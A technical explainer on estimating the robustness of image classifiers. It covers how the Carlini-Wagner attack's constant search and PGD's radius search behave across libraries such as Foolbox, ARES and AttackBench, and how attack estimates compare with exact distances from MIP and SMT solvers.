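The other reason is that the run may end too soon, which can happen even on a linear model. When c is so large that the distance term has little effect, each coordinate's gradient is constant, and Adam's scaling makes all the coordinates move at the same speed. Ignoring the change of variables, the run first crosses the boundary at the nearest point in the l-infinity norm, which is generally not the nearest point in the l2 norm. For the classifier with weights (3, 4), the l2 distance to this point is 0.202, compared with a minimum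 of 0.2. For thousands of weights drawn from a normal distribution, the ratio of the two distances is about the square root of π/2, so the first adversarial example is about 25% too far away.

A large c slows the remaining iterations, which have to remove this excess. When c is at the threshold, the penalty and the squared distance have gradients of equal size at the boundary, and when c is a thousand times larger, so is the penalty's gradient. In *attack_cw.py*, an adaptation of Foolbox's Carlini-Wagner code to the l-infinity norm, Adam's running average of squared gradients fades by only 0.1% per step. Adam therefore divides by a number that reflects the large gradient for hundreds of steps after the crossing, and the steps back towards the original image can be hundreds of times shorter than usual.

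Carlini and Wagner also use c to explain why some penalties perform badly. If the softmax function makes a penalty nearly flat at the original image, a c large enough to start the descent is far too large near the boundary. They tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ with a penalty based on reaching a target probability of at least one half, and the average constant was 10⁶. They report that the average gradient of cross-entropy is 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about half a million times larger. The gap in logits has a nearly constant slope, so one value of c can work for the whole run.

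### The search over c

Since the threshold is unknown and differs between images, the attack first raises c until a run succeeds and then narrows the interval between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. The procedure for one image is:

```
low = 0,  high = infinity,  c = starting value
best = infinity
repeat for the chosen number of search steps:
    run the attack from the original image with this c
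    if the run found any adversarial example:
        best = smaller of best and the run's shortest distance
        high = c
    else:
        low = c
    if high is still infinite:
        c = 10 * c
    else:
        c = (low + high) / 2
return best
```

Carlini's code processes images in batches but keeps a separate c, low and high for each image. A run counts as a success if the label was wrong at any iteration, even if it was correct at the last one. If the first run succeeds, low stays at zero and the procedure halves c after each further success.

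Bisection assumes that every c above the threshold works and every c below it fails. This may not hold for deep networks, because a run with a larger c may follow a different path and get stuck. The effect on the result is limited because the procedure keeps the shortest distance found across all runs. A full search therefore does at least as well as its run with the smallest working c, so the percentages that Carlini and Wagner give for that c probably somewhat understate how well the full attack performs.

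### How implementations differ

Programs that follow this procedure can still give different curves because their default settings differ. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, which documents an older version of the library, lists five search steps, while the current documentation lists nine. ARES, another attack library, uses four. The last column of the table shows the largest c each would try on an image where every run fails, assuming c grows tenfold each time.

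| Implementation | Search steps | Iterations per step | Learning rate | Starting c | Largest c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| Foolbox, older version | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Baidu | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Foolbox, current version | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 |

The largest c varies by a factor of 10,000. Carlini writes in the code comments that the starting value is unimportant if there are many search steps. With only four or five steps it matters a lot, because starting ten times lower uses up one of them.

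Tenfold steps cover the range quickly but can overshoot the threshold by almost a factor of ten, which the bisection then corrects. Doubling c would overshoot by at most a factor of two but would take sixteen runs instead of six to get from 0.01 past a threshold of 300.

The implementations also differ in where they stop. Carlini's l2 code begins with an upper bound of 10¹⁰ as a stand-in for infinity, while Baidu's code and *attack_cw.py* use infinity itself. Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016), which minimises the number of changed pixels, stops when c reaches 2,000,000.

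In all three programs with an open-ended search, if the user asks for ten or more steps, the last one sets c to the upper bound instead of bisecting. The upper bound is the smallest c that has worked so far. The attack has already run with that value from the same starting point, so the repeat should give the same answer apart from rounding errors. A comment beside this line in *attack_cw.py* reads "it's not obvious why this is useful".

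The rule matters more when no run has succeeded. Carlini's code then makes a final attempt at c = 10¹⁰, which might still work. In the other two programs the upper bound is infinite, so Adam divides infinity by infinity and can't take a meaningful step, which leaves only nine effective search steps out of ten.

The threshold for c also depends on the range of pixel values. If a program stores brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every squared distance is 65,025 times as large, and the threshold rises by the same factor. Foolbox and Baidu avoid this by dividing the squared distance by the square of the pixel range. Without this correction, the usual starting values of c would be much too low for such images.

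### From five search steps to ten

For their l2 robustness curves, Risse and colleagues raised the number of search steps from Foolbox's default of five to ten because this improved their results in practice. They left the other settings alone. An image with a small logit gap and a shallow slope shows what the extra steps can do. Let m = 0.06 and g = 0.02, which gives a distance of 3 and a threshold of 300. Starting at 0.01, the search proceeds as follows:

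| Search step | c | Minimum of the objective at distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | fails |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | fails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.01 | fails |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1 | fails |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | fails |
| 6 | 1,000 | 3 | succeeds |
| 7 | 550 | 3 | succeeds |
| 8 | 325 | 3 | succeeds |
| 9 | 212.5 | 2.125 | fails |
| 10 | 325 (repeated) | 3 | succeeds |

After five steps, the attack has found no adversarial example, so its distance estimate is infinite and the image looks unbreakable. The sixth step finds the boundary at distance 3. If all logits were multiplied by 100, the threshold for the constant on this image would be 3, and the search would succeed at its fourth step.

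If a tenth of the test images were like this one, the five-step curve would level off at 0.9. These failures have to stay in the count, because leaving them out would raise the curve and could push it above the true one, so it would no longer be a lower bound on robust error.

More steps also help when five are enough for a first success. For an image with a threshold of 15, a five-step search first succeeds at its last step, with c = 100, nearly seven times the threshold, and has no steps left for bisection. A ten-step search goes on to try 55, 32.5, 21.25 and 15.6. These smaller values can give a shorter perturbation on a real network, though they would not on a linear model with enough iterations.

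Risse and colleagues do not separate the two effects. The first probably mattered for at least some of their models, since most were trained to be more robust. Such training is meant to produce larger distances, and the threshold rises with the square of the distance if the logit gap stays the same. A search that is too short therefore tends to fail on the most robust images first. The curve of a standard network may then be nearly right while that of a defended network is much too low, which exaggerates the benefit of the defence.

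Risse and colleagues would have obtained the same curves with nine steps if their version of Foolbox treated the last step as *attack_cw.py* does. The largest c the attack could have tried would then have been 10⁶, compared with 100 under the default setting.

### Iterations and learning rate

The outer search uses only whether a run succeeded, so it raises c after any failure, whether c was too small or the attack ran out of iterations. Raising c often does little when the problem is too few iterations, because Adam's steps do not usually get longer when the gradient grows. Such an attack can fail at every c, however many search steps the user allows.

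The number of iterations multiplied by the learning rate roughly indicates how far a run can move each variable. This product is 100 for Carlini's settings, 40 for ARES and 5 for the older Foolbox settings that Risse and colleagues kept. ARES compensates for a short run with a high learning rate, but according to Foolbox's documentation, too few iterations require a large learning rate and produce poor results.

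Adam's first step moves every variable by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture, a learning rate of 0.005 changes each pixel value by 0.0025, which gives the perturbation an l2 size of 0.14. A rate of 0.01 gives 0.28, and a rate of 0.2 gives 5.5. The mean distance to the closest target on Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network was only 0.17. With a rate of 0.2, the attack therefore starts far beyond the boundary and has 200 iterations to come back, in steps that may be too coarse to settle close to it. Such settings can find some adversarial example quickly, but they are a poor choice for measuring distance.

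Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 5% of its final result within 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. They measured this on their own networks, and it may not hold for a defended network or for the lower learning rate in the older Foolbox settings.

A small c can also slow the run down directly. To avoid division by zero, Adam adds a small constant to its divisor, 10⁻⁷ in *attack_cw.py*. This constant is normally negligible, but the change of variables shrinks the gradient of a pure white or black pixel by a factor of about a million. If the logit gap changes by 1 per unit of such a pixel's brightness, the gradient at c = 0.01 is only 10⁻⁸, and Adam's step is about a tenth of its normal length. At c = 1 the step is almost normal. MNIST images are mostly black, so a run at a small c may fail even though c is above the threshold, and the search then moves on to larger values than the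 one-dimensional formula gives.

Early stopping also interacts with c. Baidu's code compares the objective with its earlier value after every tenth of the iterations and ends the run unless it has fallen by at least 0.01%. This saves time when c is far too small. When c is large, it can end a run too soon, because the image keeps crossing the boundary in both directions. With c = 100, a logit gap of 0.01 on the wrong side adds 1 to the objective, while the squared distance of a typical adversarial example for an undefended CIFAR-10 network is about 0.03. If a check falls while the image is on the wrong side, the run stops even though the perturbation may still be shrinking.

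Foolbox turns early stopping on by default in both versions. The older documentation describes a test for lack of progress, like Baidu's, while the current documentation describes an option that stops the run once it has found an adversarial example. If that description is literally accurate, the option removes the iterations that would shorten the perturbation after the first success. Turning it off is safer for a robustness curve, although every search step then runs to the end. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* presents an attack that needs no search over c, because it adjusts the perturbation's size directly during a single run.

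## How can PGD, which works within a fixed radius, measure a distance?

One run of projected gradient descent (PGD), which has no trade-off constant, shows only whether the attack succeeds within a given radius ε. Estimating the distance therefore requires searching for the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds.

### One run at one radius

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to train networks and to attack them. The attack tries to solve

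$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y),$$

where L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy for the right label y. A run for one image x goes as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within l-infinity distance ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Raise each value whose gradient is positive by the step size α, and lower each value whose gradient is negative by α.
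4. Clip each value to within ε of its original, and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big),$$

where Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region. For the l-infinity norm this takes only the clipping in step 4.

If the loss were linear, no l-infinity step of size α would raise it more than moving every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The minimal l-infinity perturbation of a linear classifier moves every coordinate with a nonzero weight equally far for the same reason. Using the sign also makes the length of the step independent of the gradient's size, so a nearly flat loss does not slow the attack unless the computed gradient is exactly zero. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102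 implementations of 20 attacks and found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient in some way.

PGD without the random start is the basic iterative method, also called iterative gradient sign. If PGD takes a single step of size ε from the original image, it is the fast gradient sign method.

The l2 version differs in the step and the projection. It divides the gradient by its l2 norm and multiplies the result by α, so each step has l2 length α. If the total perturbation δ is then longer than ε, the attack multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. Clipping the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 afterwards can't push the image outside the ball, because it only moves values closer to the originals.

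The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) shows how running PGD at different radii locates the boundary. The point with score 1 is at l-infinity distance 1/7, or about 0.143, from the boundary. PGD lowers both coordinates by ε. At ε = 0.15 the final score is 1 − 7 × 0.15 = −0.05, so the attack succeeds. At ε = 0.14 it is 0.02, so the attack fails. Every run gives the right answer here, so a search over ε can find the distance to any precision.

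### Why researchers use PGD for the l-infinity norm

Carlini and Wagner first tried to extend their own attack to l-infinity by minimising

$$c\,f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty.$$

Gradient descent gave very poor results because the maximum norm penalises only the largest change. Suppose one pixel value has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The norm penalty reduces the larger change but not the smaller one, which the misclassification penalty may still be increasing. After a step, the smaller change has become the larger one, and the search can keep alternating between two poor solutions.

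Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the norm with a penalty on every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

$$c\,f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(\delta_i-\tau,\;0).$$

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever a round ends with all changes below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues from its current solution. It stops at the first round that ends with any change at or above τ. The attack also finds a suitable c by repeated doubling.

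PGD needs neither c nor the extra penalty, because clipping restrains all the values at once. Carlini and Wagner's own results in 2017 already showed that little is lost by this simpler approach. They compared their l-infinity attack with iterative gradient sign, for which they searched for the smallest successful radius and kept the step size at 1/256. Both attacks succeeded on every image, with these mean distances:

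| Images and target label | Carlini-Wagner, l-infinity version | Iterative gradient sign with a search over the radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, closest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, farthest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, closest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, farthest | 0.019 | 0.023 |

The Carlini-Wagner version is better in five of the six rows, but a robustness curve requires the distance to the closest wrong label. On that measure, the sign attack was slightly worse on MNIST and 15% better on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, both attacks reached 0.004 when any wrong label counted. The sign attack was also about ten times faster. A single gradient-sign step did much worse than the sign attack. With the same kind of search, it gave closest-label distances of 0.22 on MNIST and 0.015 on CIFAR-10.

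### A fixed grid or a search for each image

One way to draw the curve is to run PGD on all the test images at several radii and plot the share of errors at each. Scionis and colleagues did this with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run in sequence at one radius. For each model, they used the customary radius and nine percentiles of the distances their pool of attacks had found. Percentiles place the radii where the curve rises, but choosing them this way requires a good estimate of the curve beforehand.

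They then joined the points with straight lines, which is reasonable for estimating an area but no longer guarantees that the estimated robust error lies on or below the true curve. If an attack finds errors on 30% of images at 2/255 and on 70% at 4/255, a straight line gives 50% at 3/255, but the true figure could be barely above 30%. To keep the guarantee, the plot has to stay level at 30% until 4/255 and then jump to 70%. An image on which the attack has succeeded at one radius should count as an error at every larger radius, which keeps the curve from falling and lets later runs skip the image.

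The alternative is to bisect over the radius separately for each image, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does over c. Each test halves the interval between a radius at which PGD fails and one at which it succeeds. Over the range from 0 to 0.3, ten tests on an even grid place each distance in an interval 0.03 wide, while ten bisection tests narrow the interval to 0.0003, less than a tenth of a brightness level.

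Bisection is less convenient to run in batches than the grid, because after the first test the images need different radii. Of the six attack libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested, only AdvLib let fixed-budget attacks use a different radius for each image. The grid also tests every radius regardless of the results at the others, so one failed run affects the estimate less.

### The search built into Foolbox

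*Foolbox* (2017), the paper that introduced the library that Risse and colleagues used, states that the library's attacks tune their own settings to find the minimal perturbation. For PGD, this meant a search over the radius. The documentation of Foolbox 2.3.0 lists these defaults:

| Setting | PGD | Basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|
| Starting radius | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Starting step size | 0.01 | 0.05 |
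| Iterations per run | 40 | 10 |
| Search steps | 20 | 20 |
| Random start | no | no |
| Stop the run at the first adversarial example | yes | yes |

The radius and step size in the table are starting values. The search scales both by the same factor, so PGD's step size is always one thirtieth of the radius.

Risse and colleagues do not name the version they used, but they give five search steps as the default for the Carlini-Wagner attack. This matches *attack_cw.py*, which adapts code from version 1.9, so they probably used a version with the built-in radius search. If so, each of their l-infinity distances came from about 20 PGD runs of up to 40 iterations, all starting at the original image.

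Version 1.8.0 of Foolbox documents the same joint search, and version 2.4.0 keeps it under the label "v1". By version 3.0.2, the l2 PGD attack no longer has a search option, so anyone who wants distances from it has to supply the search. The current version likewise expresses the l2 step size as a fraction of the radius, 0.025 by default, and takes 50 steps from a random start.

By default, the library's older versions also measure the size of a change by mean squared distance for every attack, including the l-infinity ones. The adversarial example with the smallest mean squared change may not have the smallest maximum change, so the user should switch the measure to l-infinity before drawing an l-infinity curve.

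### Why the step size has to follow the radius

A step size that suits one radius may not suit another. Suppose the step size stays at 0.01 while the search lowers the radius to 0.004. From the original image, the first step moves every pixel value past the limit, and the projection brings it back to 0.004 above or below its original value. Whenever the gradient for a pixel value changes sign, that value jumps to the opposite limit. The attack can then try only perturbations that change nearly every pixel value by the full radius, so it misses adversarial examples that need some values to change by less.

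At large radii, a step of 0.01 is too small instead. Forty such steps can move a value by at most 0.4, so the attack can't reach the limit when the radius is 1. If the step size is one thirtieth of the radius, 30 steps can move a value from its original to the limit at any radius, which leaves ten of the 40 steps for corrections.

Carlini and Wagner's fixed step size of 1/256 was coarse by this standard. Their mean distance was two steps on CIFAR-10 (0.0078) and one step on ImageNet (0.004). A finer step might have improved the sign attack's results further.

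PGD can need more steps when it starts from a random point. Foolbox 2.3.0 has a separate PGD attack with a random start, but it uses the same step size and number of iterations. A value that starts at one limit needs 60 steps to reach the other, and the attack takes only 40. On a linear classifier with thousands of inputs, if the starting values are spread evenly and the pixel limits have no effect, a third of the values stop short of the best position. The attack then achieves about 8/9 of the possible change in the score, so the smallest successful radius is about 9/8 of the true distance, or 12.5% too large. Using 60 iterations removes this error.

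The current default for l2 has a similar weakness because it starts at a random point in the l2 ball. In thousands of dimensions, such a point almost certainly lies near the surface, in a direction nearly at right angles to the best one. On a linear classifier, 50 steps, each 0.025 times the radius, then achieve about 85% of the possible change in the score, so the estimated distance is about 18% too large. Starting at the original image would give the exact distance after 40 steps.

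### What one wrong failure does to a bisection

Suppose an image's true distance is 0.047 and the search begins with a bracket from 0 to 0.3. The table shows the steps of the search in two cases: when PGD is right at every radius, and when it wrongly fails at a radius of 0.075.

| Halving | PGD always right: radius and result | Bracket afterwards | Wrong failure at 0.075: radius and result | Bracket afterwards |
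|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15, succeeds | 0 to 0.15 | 0.15, succeeds | 0 to 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.075, succeeds | 0 to 0.075 | 0.075, fails | 0.075 to 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.0375, fails | 0.0375 to 0.075 | 0.1125, succeeds | 0.075 to 0.1125 |
| 4 | 0.0563, succeeds | 0.0375 to 0.0563 | 0.0938, succeeds | 0.075 to 0.0938 |
| 5 | 0.0469, fails | 0.0469 to 0.0563 | 0.0844, succeeds | 0.075 to 0.0844 |

If PGD finds an adversarial example whenever one exists within the radius, then after five halvings of the search interval the distance lies between 0.0469 and 0.0563. The estimate is the upper end, because the attack found an adversarial example at that radius but not at the lower one. This estimate is 20% too large, and further halvings reduce the error.

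After PGD wrongly fails at 0.075, the search never tests a smaller radius again. The estimate is 80% too large after five halvings, and more halvings can only bring it down to 0.075, which is still 60% too large. Twenty halvings would shrink the bracket to less than a millionth, so the result would look very precise despite this error. A shorter search with more iterations in each run would usually be a better use of the same computing time.

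Earlier mistakes cause larger errors. A wrong failure at 0.15 would make the estimate more than three times the true distance, while one at 0.0563 would make it about 20% too large. If many images share the same starting bracket, wrong failures also make their estimates cluster just above the same few radii, such as 0.075 and 0.15. The curve then has steep steps there, caused by the search rather than the classifier.

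### Why PGD can succeed at one radius and fail at a larger one

Bisection assumes that an attack which succeeds at one radius would also succeed at every larger one. The true robust error never decreases as the radius grows, but PGD follows only one path through the ball of permitted perturbations. That path changes with the radius, so PGD can succeed at one radius and fail at a larger one.

One cause is the step size. If it grows with the radius, the first step moves the image to a different point, where the gradient may have a different direction. The attack may then climb towards a local maximum of the loss at which the classifier still labels the image correctly. Random starts have a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, doubling the radius multiplies the volume of the ball by 2 to the power of 3,072, ignoring pixel limits, so a random start in the larger ball practically never falls inside the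 smaller one.

The loss can also cause the problem, because with more than two classes a higher cross-entropy does not always mean that the classifier is closer to an error. For example, if the right label has a probability of 0.45 and one wrong label has 0.55, the classifier errs with a cross-entropy of 0.80. If the right label has 0.40 and two wrong labels have 0.30 each, the classifier is right, but the cross-entropy is higher, at 0.92. When only the larger ball contains such a correctly classified point with a higher loss, PGD can fail in that ball even if it finds the highest loss.

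### Making wrong failures rarer and less costly

The highest wrong-label logit minus the correct label's logit avoids this defect because it is positive exactly when the classifier errs. If the ball contains any adversarial example, the point where this gap is largest is therefore adversarial. PGD can use the gap as its loss, although it may still get stuck before reaching the maximum.

The choice of loss may matter a great deal. Cinà and colleagues tested several implementations of Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They scored each attack by how close its curve came to one built from the smallest perturbation that any attack had found for each image, with 100% for a perfect match. On ImageNet, AdvLib's implementation scored 97% in l-infinity and the original code 39.1%. In l2 the scores were 95.9% and 36.2%. The original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib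 uses a ratio of logit gaps by default. The two programs also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap the loss explains.

Restarts address failures that depend on the starting point. If each run failed 20% of the time, independently of the others, three runs would all fail only 0.8% of the time. Evidence from Mądry and colleagues suggests that restarts add little on some networks. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at many local maxima, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They acknowledge that isolated maxima with a much higher loss could still exist.

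This clustering suggests that large errors in the estimated distance should be rare on such networks. At radii far above the true distance, almost any of the maxima should have a high enough loss to cause a misclassification, so an early wrong failure should be rare. Near the true distance, a small difference in loss can decide whether a run succeeds, but a wrong failure there changes the estimate only slightly. Neither point holds for a model with gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to the attack.

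Restarts also take computing time away from the search. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs APGD from five random points by default, while the original code uses one. In the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, the toolbox's implementation scored 26% and the original 90.9%. Cinà and colleagues explain that the restarts used up the allowed queries before the search reached the smaller radii. Restarts can be worthwhile when more queries are available. Scionis and colleagues used a selection procedure to choose a set of l-infinity attacks for a budget of 12,000 queries, and 6,000 of those queries went to restarts of an APGD variant.

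More iterations help when a run is still making progress at the end, and a shrinking step size helps when the steps keep jumping over a narrow region of misclassified inputs. None of the attacks that ranked first in *AttackBench* used a fixed step size.

Another remedy, which needs no extra runs, is to report the measured size of the perturbation instead of the radius. In the example above, suppose that the image's score falls steadily as PGD moves away from the original and that the run stops at the first error. At a radius of 0.3, Foolbox's step size is 0.01, so the label changes on the fifth step, when the perturbation measures 0.05. This single run gives an estimate only 6% too large, which is better than reporting the radius after five halvings. If PGD later misses an error that exists within a radius of 0.075, the estimate is no worse, because the perturbation of 0.05 has already been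 found.

Measuring the size of an early success works best without a random start. With one, some of the 3,072 values are almost certain to begin very close to the limit, so the measured l-infinity size is likely to be nearly the whole radius. PGD's loss does not reward moving those values back towards the original. Random starts can still make individual runs more reliable, so running PGD once from the original image and then from random points gives both informative sizes and better reliability.

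### Doubling before bisecting

Cinà and colleagues needed distances from PGD and other fixed-budget attacks to compare them with minimum-norm attacks. Their search starts at a radius of 1/255 for l-infinity and 1 for l2. It doubles the radius if the attack fails and halves it if the attack succeeds. Once it has found both a radius that fails and one that succeeds, it bisects between them. The search has ten steps and a limit of 2,000 queries, which leaves 100 iterations per step if each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass.

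For the image at distance 0.047, just under 12/255, the attack fails at radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels and succeeds at 16. Bisection then tests 12, where the attack succeeds, and 10, 11, 11.5 and 11.75, where it fails. After these ten steps, the bracket runs from 11.75/255 to 12/255 (0.0461 to 0.0471).

For this image, ten steps of ordinary bisection from 0.3 would leave a bracket less than a third as wide. Doubling and halving works better at small distances. If the true distance is 0.001, ten bisection steps from 0.3 leave a bracket 29% as wide as the distance. The search used by Cinà and colleagues succeeds at 1/255 and 0.5/255, fails at 0.25/255, and uses its remaining seven steps to narrow the bracket to less than 1% of the distance. It therefore suits a comparison that includes both undefended networks, whose distances are often tiny, and defended ones.

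If the attack fails at a radius where an adversarial example exists, the search still raises the lower end of the bracket permanently. But *AttackBench* stores the closest adversarial example found at any point in any run and measures its actual distance from the original input, so an earlier success can reduce the resulting error. With this search, APGD did as well in l-infinity on CIFAR-10 as the best attacks designed to minimise the perturbation.

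### Changing the radius during a single run

A search that restarts the attack at every radius discards most of the information the previous run gathered about the boundary. Scionis and colleagues built APGDmin, a version of APGD that changes the radius as it runs. It works for the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms.

APGDmin sets its first radius by treating the network as linear near the original image and estimating the distance to the boundary from the dual norm of the gradient. For the linear example with score 1 and weights (3, 4), this kind of estimate gives 1/7 in l-infinity, which is exact. On a real network, the estimate is only a starting point.

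After each step, APGDmin checks whether the classifier mislabels the perturbed input. If it does, the attack shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far. Otherwise, it expands the radius. These adjustments become smaller over the run, following a cosine curve, and the step size changes in proportion to the radius. At certain checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best adversarial example it has found.

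The attack can therefore recover from a failure at one radius. The radius grows again, the image keeps moving, and a later success can bring the radius back below the value at which the attack failed. Bisection, by contrast, never tries a radius smaller than one at which the attack has failed. The estimate still depends on the path of one run, which can settle near a distant part of the boundary and miss a closer one. For this reason, Scionis and colleagues also ran APGDmin from five random starting points and aimed it separately at the nine most likely wrong labels. They allowed each run 500 iterations, or 1,000 queries, half of what *AttackBench* allows for a complete search over the radius.

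## How close do the estimates come to the true distances?

Researchers can compare an attack's estimates with the true distances only on networks small enough for an exact solver. On these networks, PGD and the l-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack overestimate the distance to the decision boundary by roughly 10% to 20% on average. The error for a single image can be much larger.

### Why exact distances are rarely available

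The networks in these comparisons consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given radius is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case.

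Marro and Lombardi's proof converts 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a search for adversarial examples. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a given formula. They build a network from the formula, with one input per variable, and count any input above 0.5 as true. The network outputs 1 if the values satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. The original input has every value at exactly 0.5, where the network always outputs 0. Perturbations of l-infinity size up to 0.5 reach every combination of true and false, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast exact attack would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. The result also holds for the l2 norm.

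These networks are artificial, and the theorem does not show that any particular trained network is hard to solve. But it helps explain why attacks take so much less computation than exact solvers. Running the classifier once is enough to confirm an adversarial example, but proving that an image has none within the radius requires ruling out every point there.

### How an exact solver works

Take a network with a single input x and two ReLU units:

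$$h_1=\max(3+4x,\,0),\qquad h_2=\max(1+5x,\,0),\qquad s=h_1-h_2-1.$$

The answer is right when the score s is positive. At the original input, x = 0, the score is 1. Each unit is either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, with output zero. Once the state of both units is fixed, the network is linear, and the nearest error is easy to find:

| Active units | Values of x | Score | Nearest error |
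|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.2 and above | 1 − x | x = 1 |
| Only the first | −0.75 to −0.2 | 2 + 4x | x = −0.5 |
| Neither | −0.75 and below | −1 | x = −0.75 |
| Only the second | none | | |

The true distance is 0.5. An attack that follows the slope from x = 0 moves right, because the score falls in that direction, and reports a distance of 1.

Real networks have too many combinations to list. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unit a binary variable a instead. If the unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y has to satisfy

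$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le u\,a,\quad y\le z-l\,(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z. For the l-infinity norm, everything else in the problem is linear, so a standard solver can minimise the perturbation's size. The solver starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1. Every solution to the real problem is also allowed in this easier one, so the easier problem's minimum is a lower bound on the distance. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one with a particular a fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, solves both, and keeps splitting. It discards a branch when its lower bound exceeds the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far. When no branch remains, that perturbation is minimal.

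A unit needs a binary variable only if its sum can change sign within the radius. The difficulty therefore depends more on the number of these unstable units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLU units each, at an l-infinity radius of 0.1. A network trained with a robust loss had 121 unstable units per image on average and took 3.5 seconds. An adversarially trained one had 546 and took 136 seconds.

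Reluplex, another exact solver, combines linear arithmetic with a logical search over the states of the units, an approach known as satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). It determines only whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, so finding the minimal distance requires bisection. A negative result from Reluplex proves that no such example exists, so the bisection can't overestimate the minimal distance, as a search with PGD can when PGD misses an example.

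Exact methods are limited to small networks because each unstable unit can double the number of cases to check. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, they can handle about 10,000 units in roughly six layers, or 100,000 units if the network was trained to be easier to verify. These figures are for a yes-or-no answer at one radius. Larger radii are usually harder because more units become unstable. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for perturbations that change a limited number of pixels, solved 99.8% of its test cases at three pixels but 86.6% at five.

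### How large the gap is on average

The first comparison used the Carlini-Wagner attack. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units and took ten test images. They aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong labels for each image, which gave 90 cases, and then ran Reluplex until it found the minimal distance to within 0.001. They did this for both the l-infinity and l1 norms, and repeated it on an adversarially trained copy of the network.

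In l-infinity, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network. The mean distance in those cases was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for Reluplex, whose examples were on average 11.6% closer. In l1, Reluplex finished only six cases on the ordinary network, too few to interpret, and 64 on the adversarially trained network, where its examples were on average 6.3% closer. Reluplex may finish fewer cases in l1 partly because the absolute values in this norm add a ReLU unit for each of the 784 pixels.

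Some individual errors are much larger than these averages. Carlini and colleagues often found that the true nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's. For an image of the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the solver's examples were between 21% and 47% closer, depending on the target label. At the upper end, the attack's distance is nearly twice the true one. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest example, as in the one-input network above. A small step towards the true nearest example was enough for gradient descent to find it, but random steps helped little. An image with a large error for one target label often had large errors for others, so taking the closest result over all nine targets can't be relied on to remove the error.

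Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, using only l-infinity distances. They used about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nine small networks per dataset, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. They computed the exact distances with MIPVerify, the solver of Tjeng and colleagues, and limited the main run on each image to two hours. The whole project took about 45,000 core-hours. They published the results as a dataset, UG100, which others can use to test new attacks.

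For PGD, they first shrank the radius by a quarter at a time, up to 30 times, and then bisected it 20 times, with up to 5,000 iterations per run. They also changed the attacks to return the closest adversarial example found at any point. These were the results with their strongest settings, averaged over the networks:

| Attack | Mean overestimate, MNIST | Mean overestimate, CIFAR-10 | Within 1/255 of the truth, MNIST | Within 1/255 of the truth, CIFAR-10 |
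|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with radius search | 11.0% | 19.4% | 52% | 77% |
| Carlini-Wagner, l-infinity version | 17.5% | 10.7% | 48% | 90% |
| DeepFool, l-infinity version | 21.6% | 6.1% | 44% | 95% |
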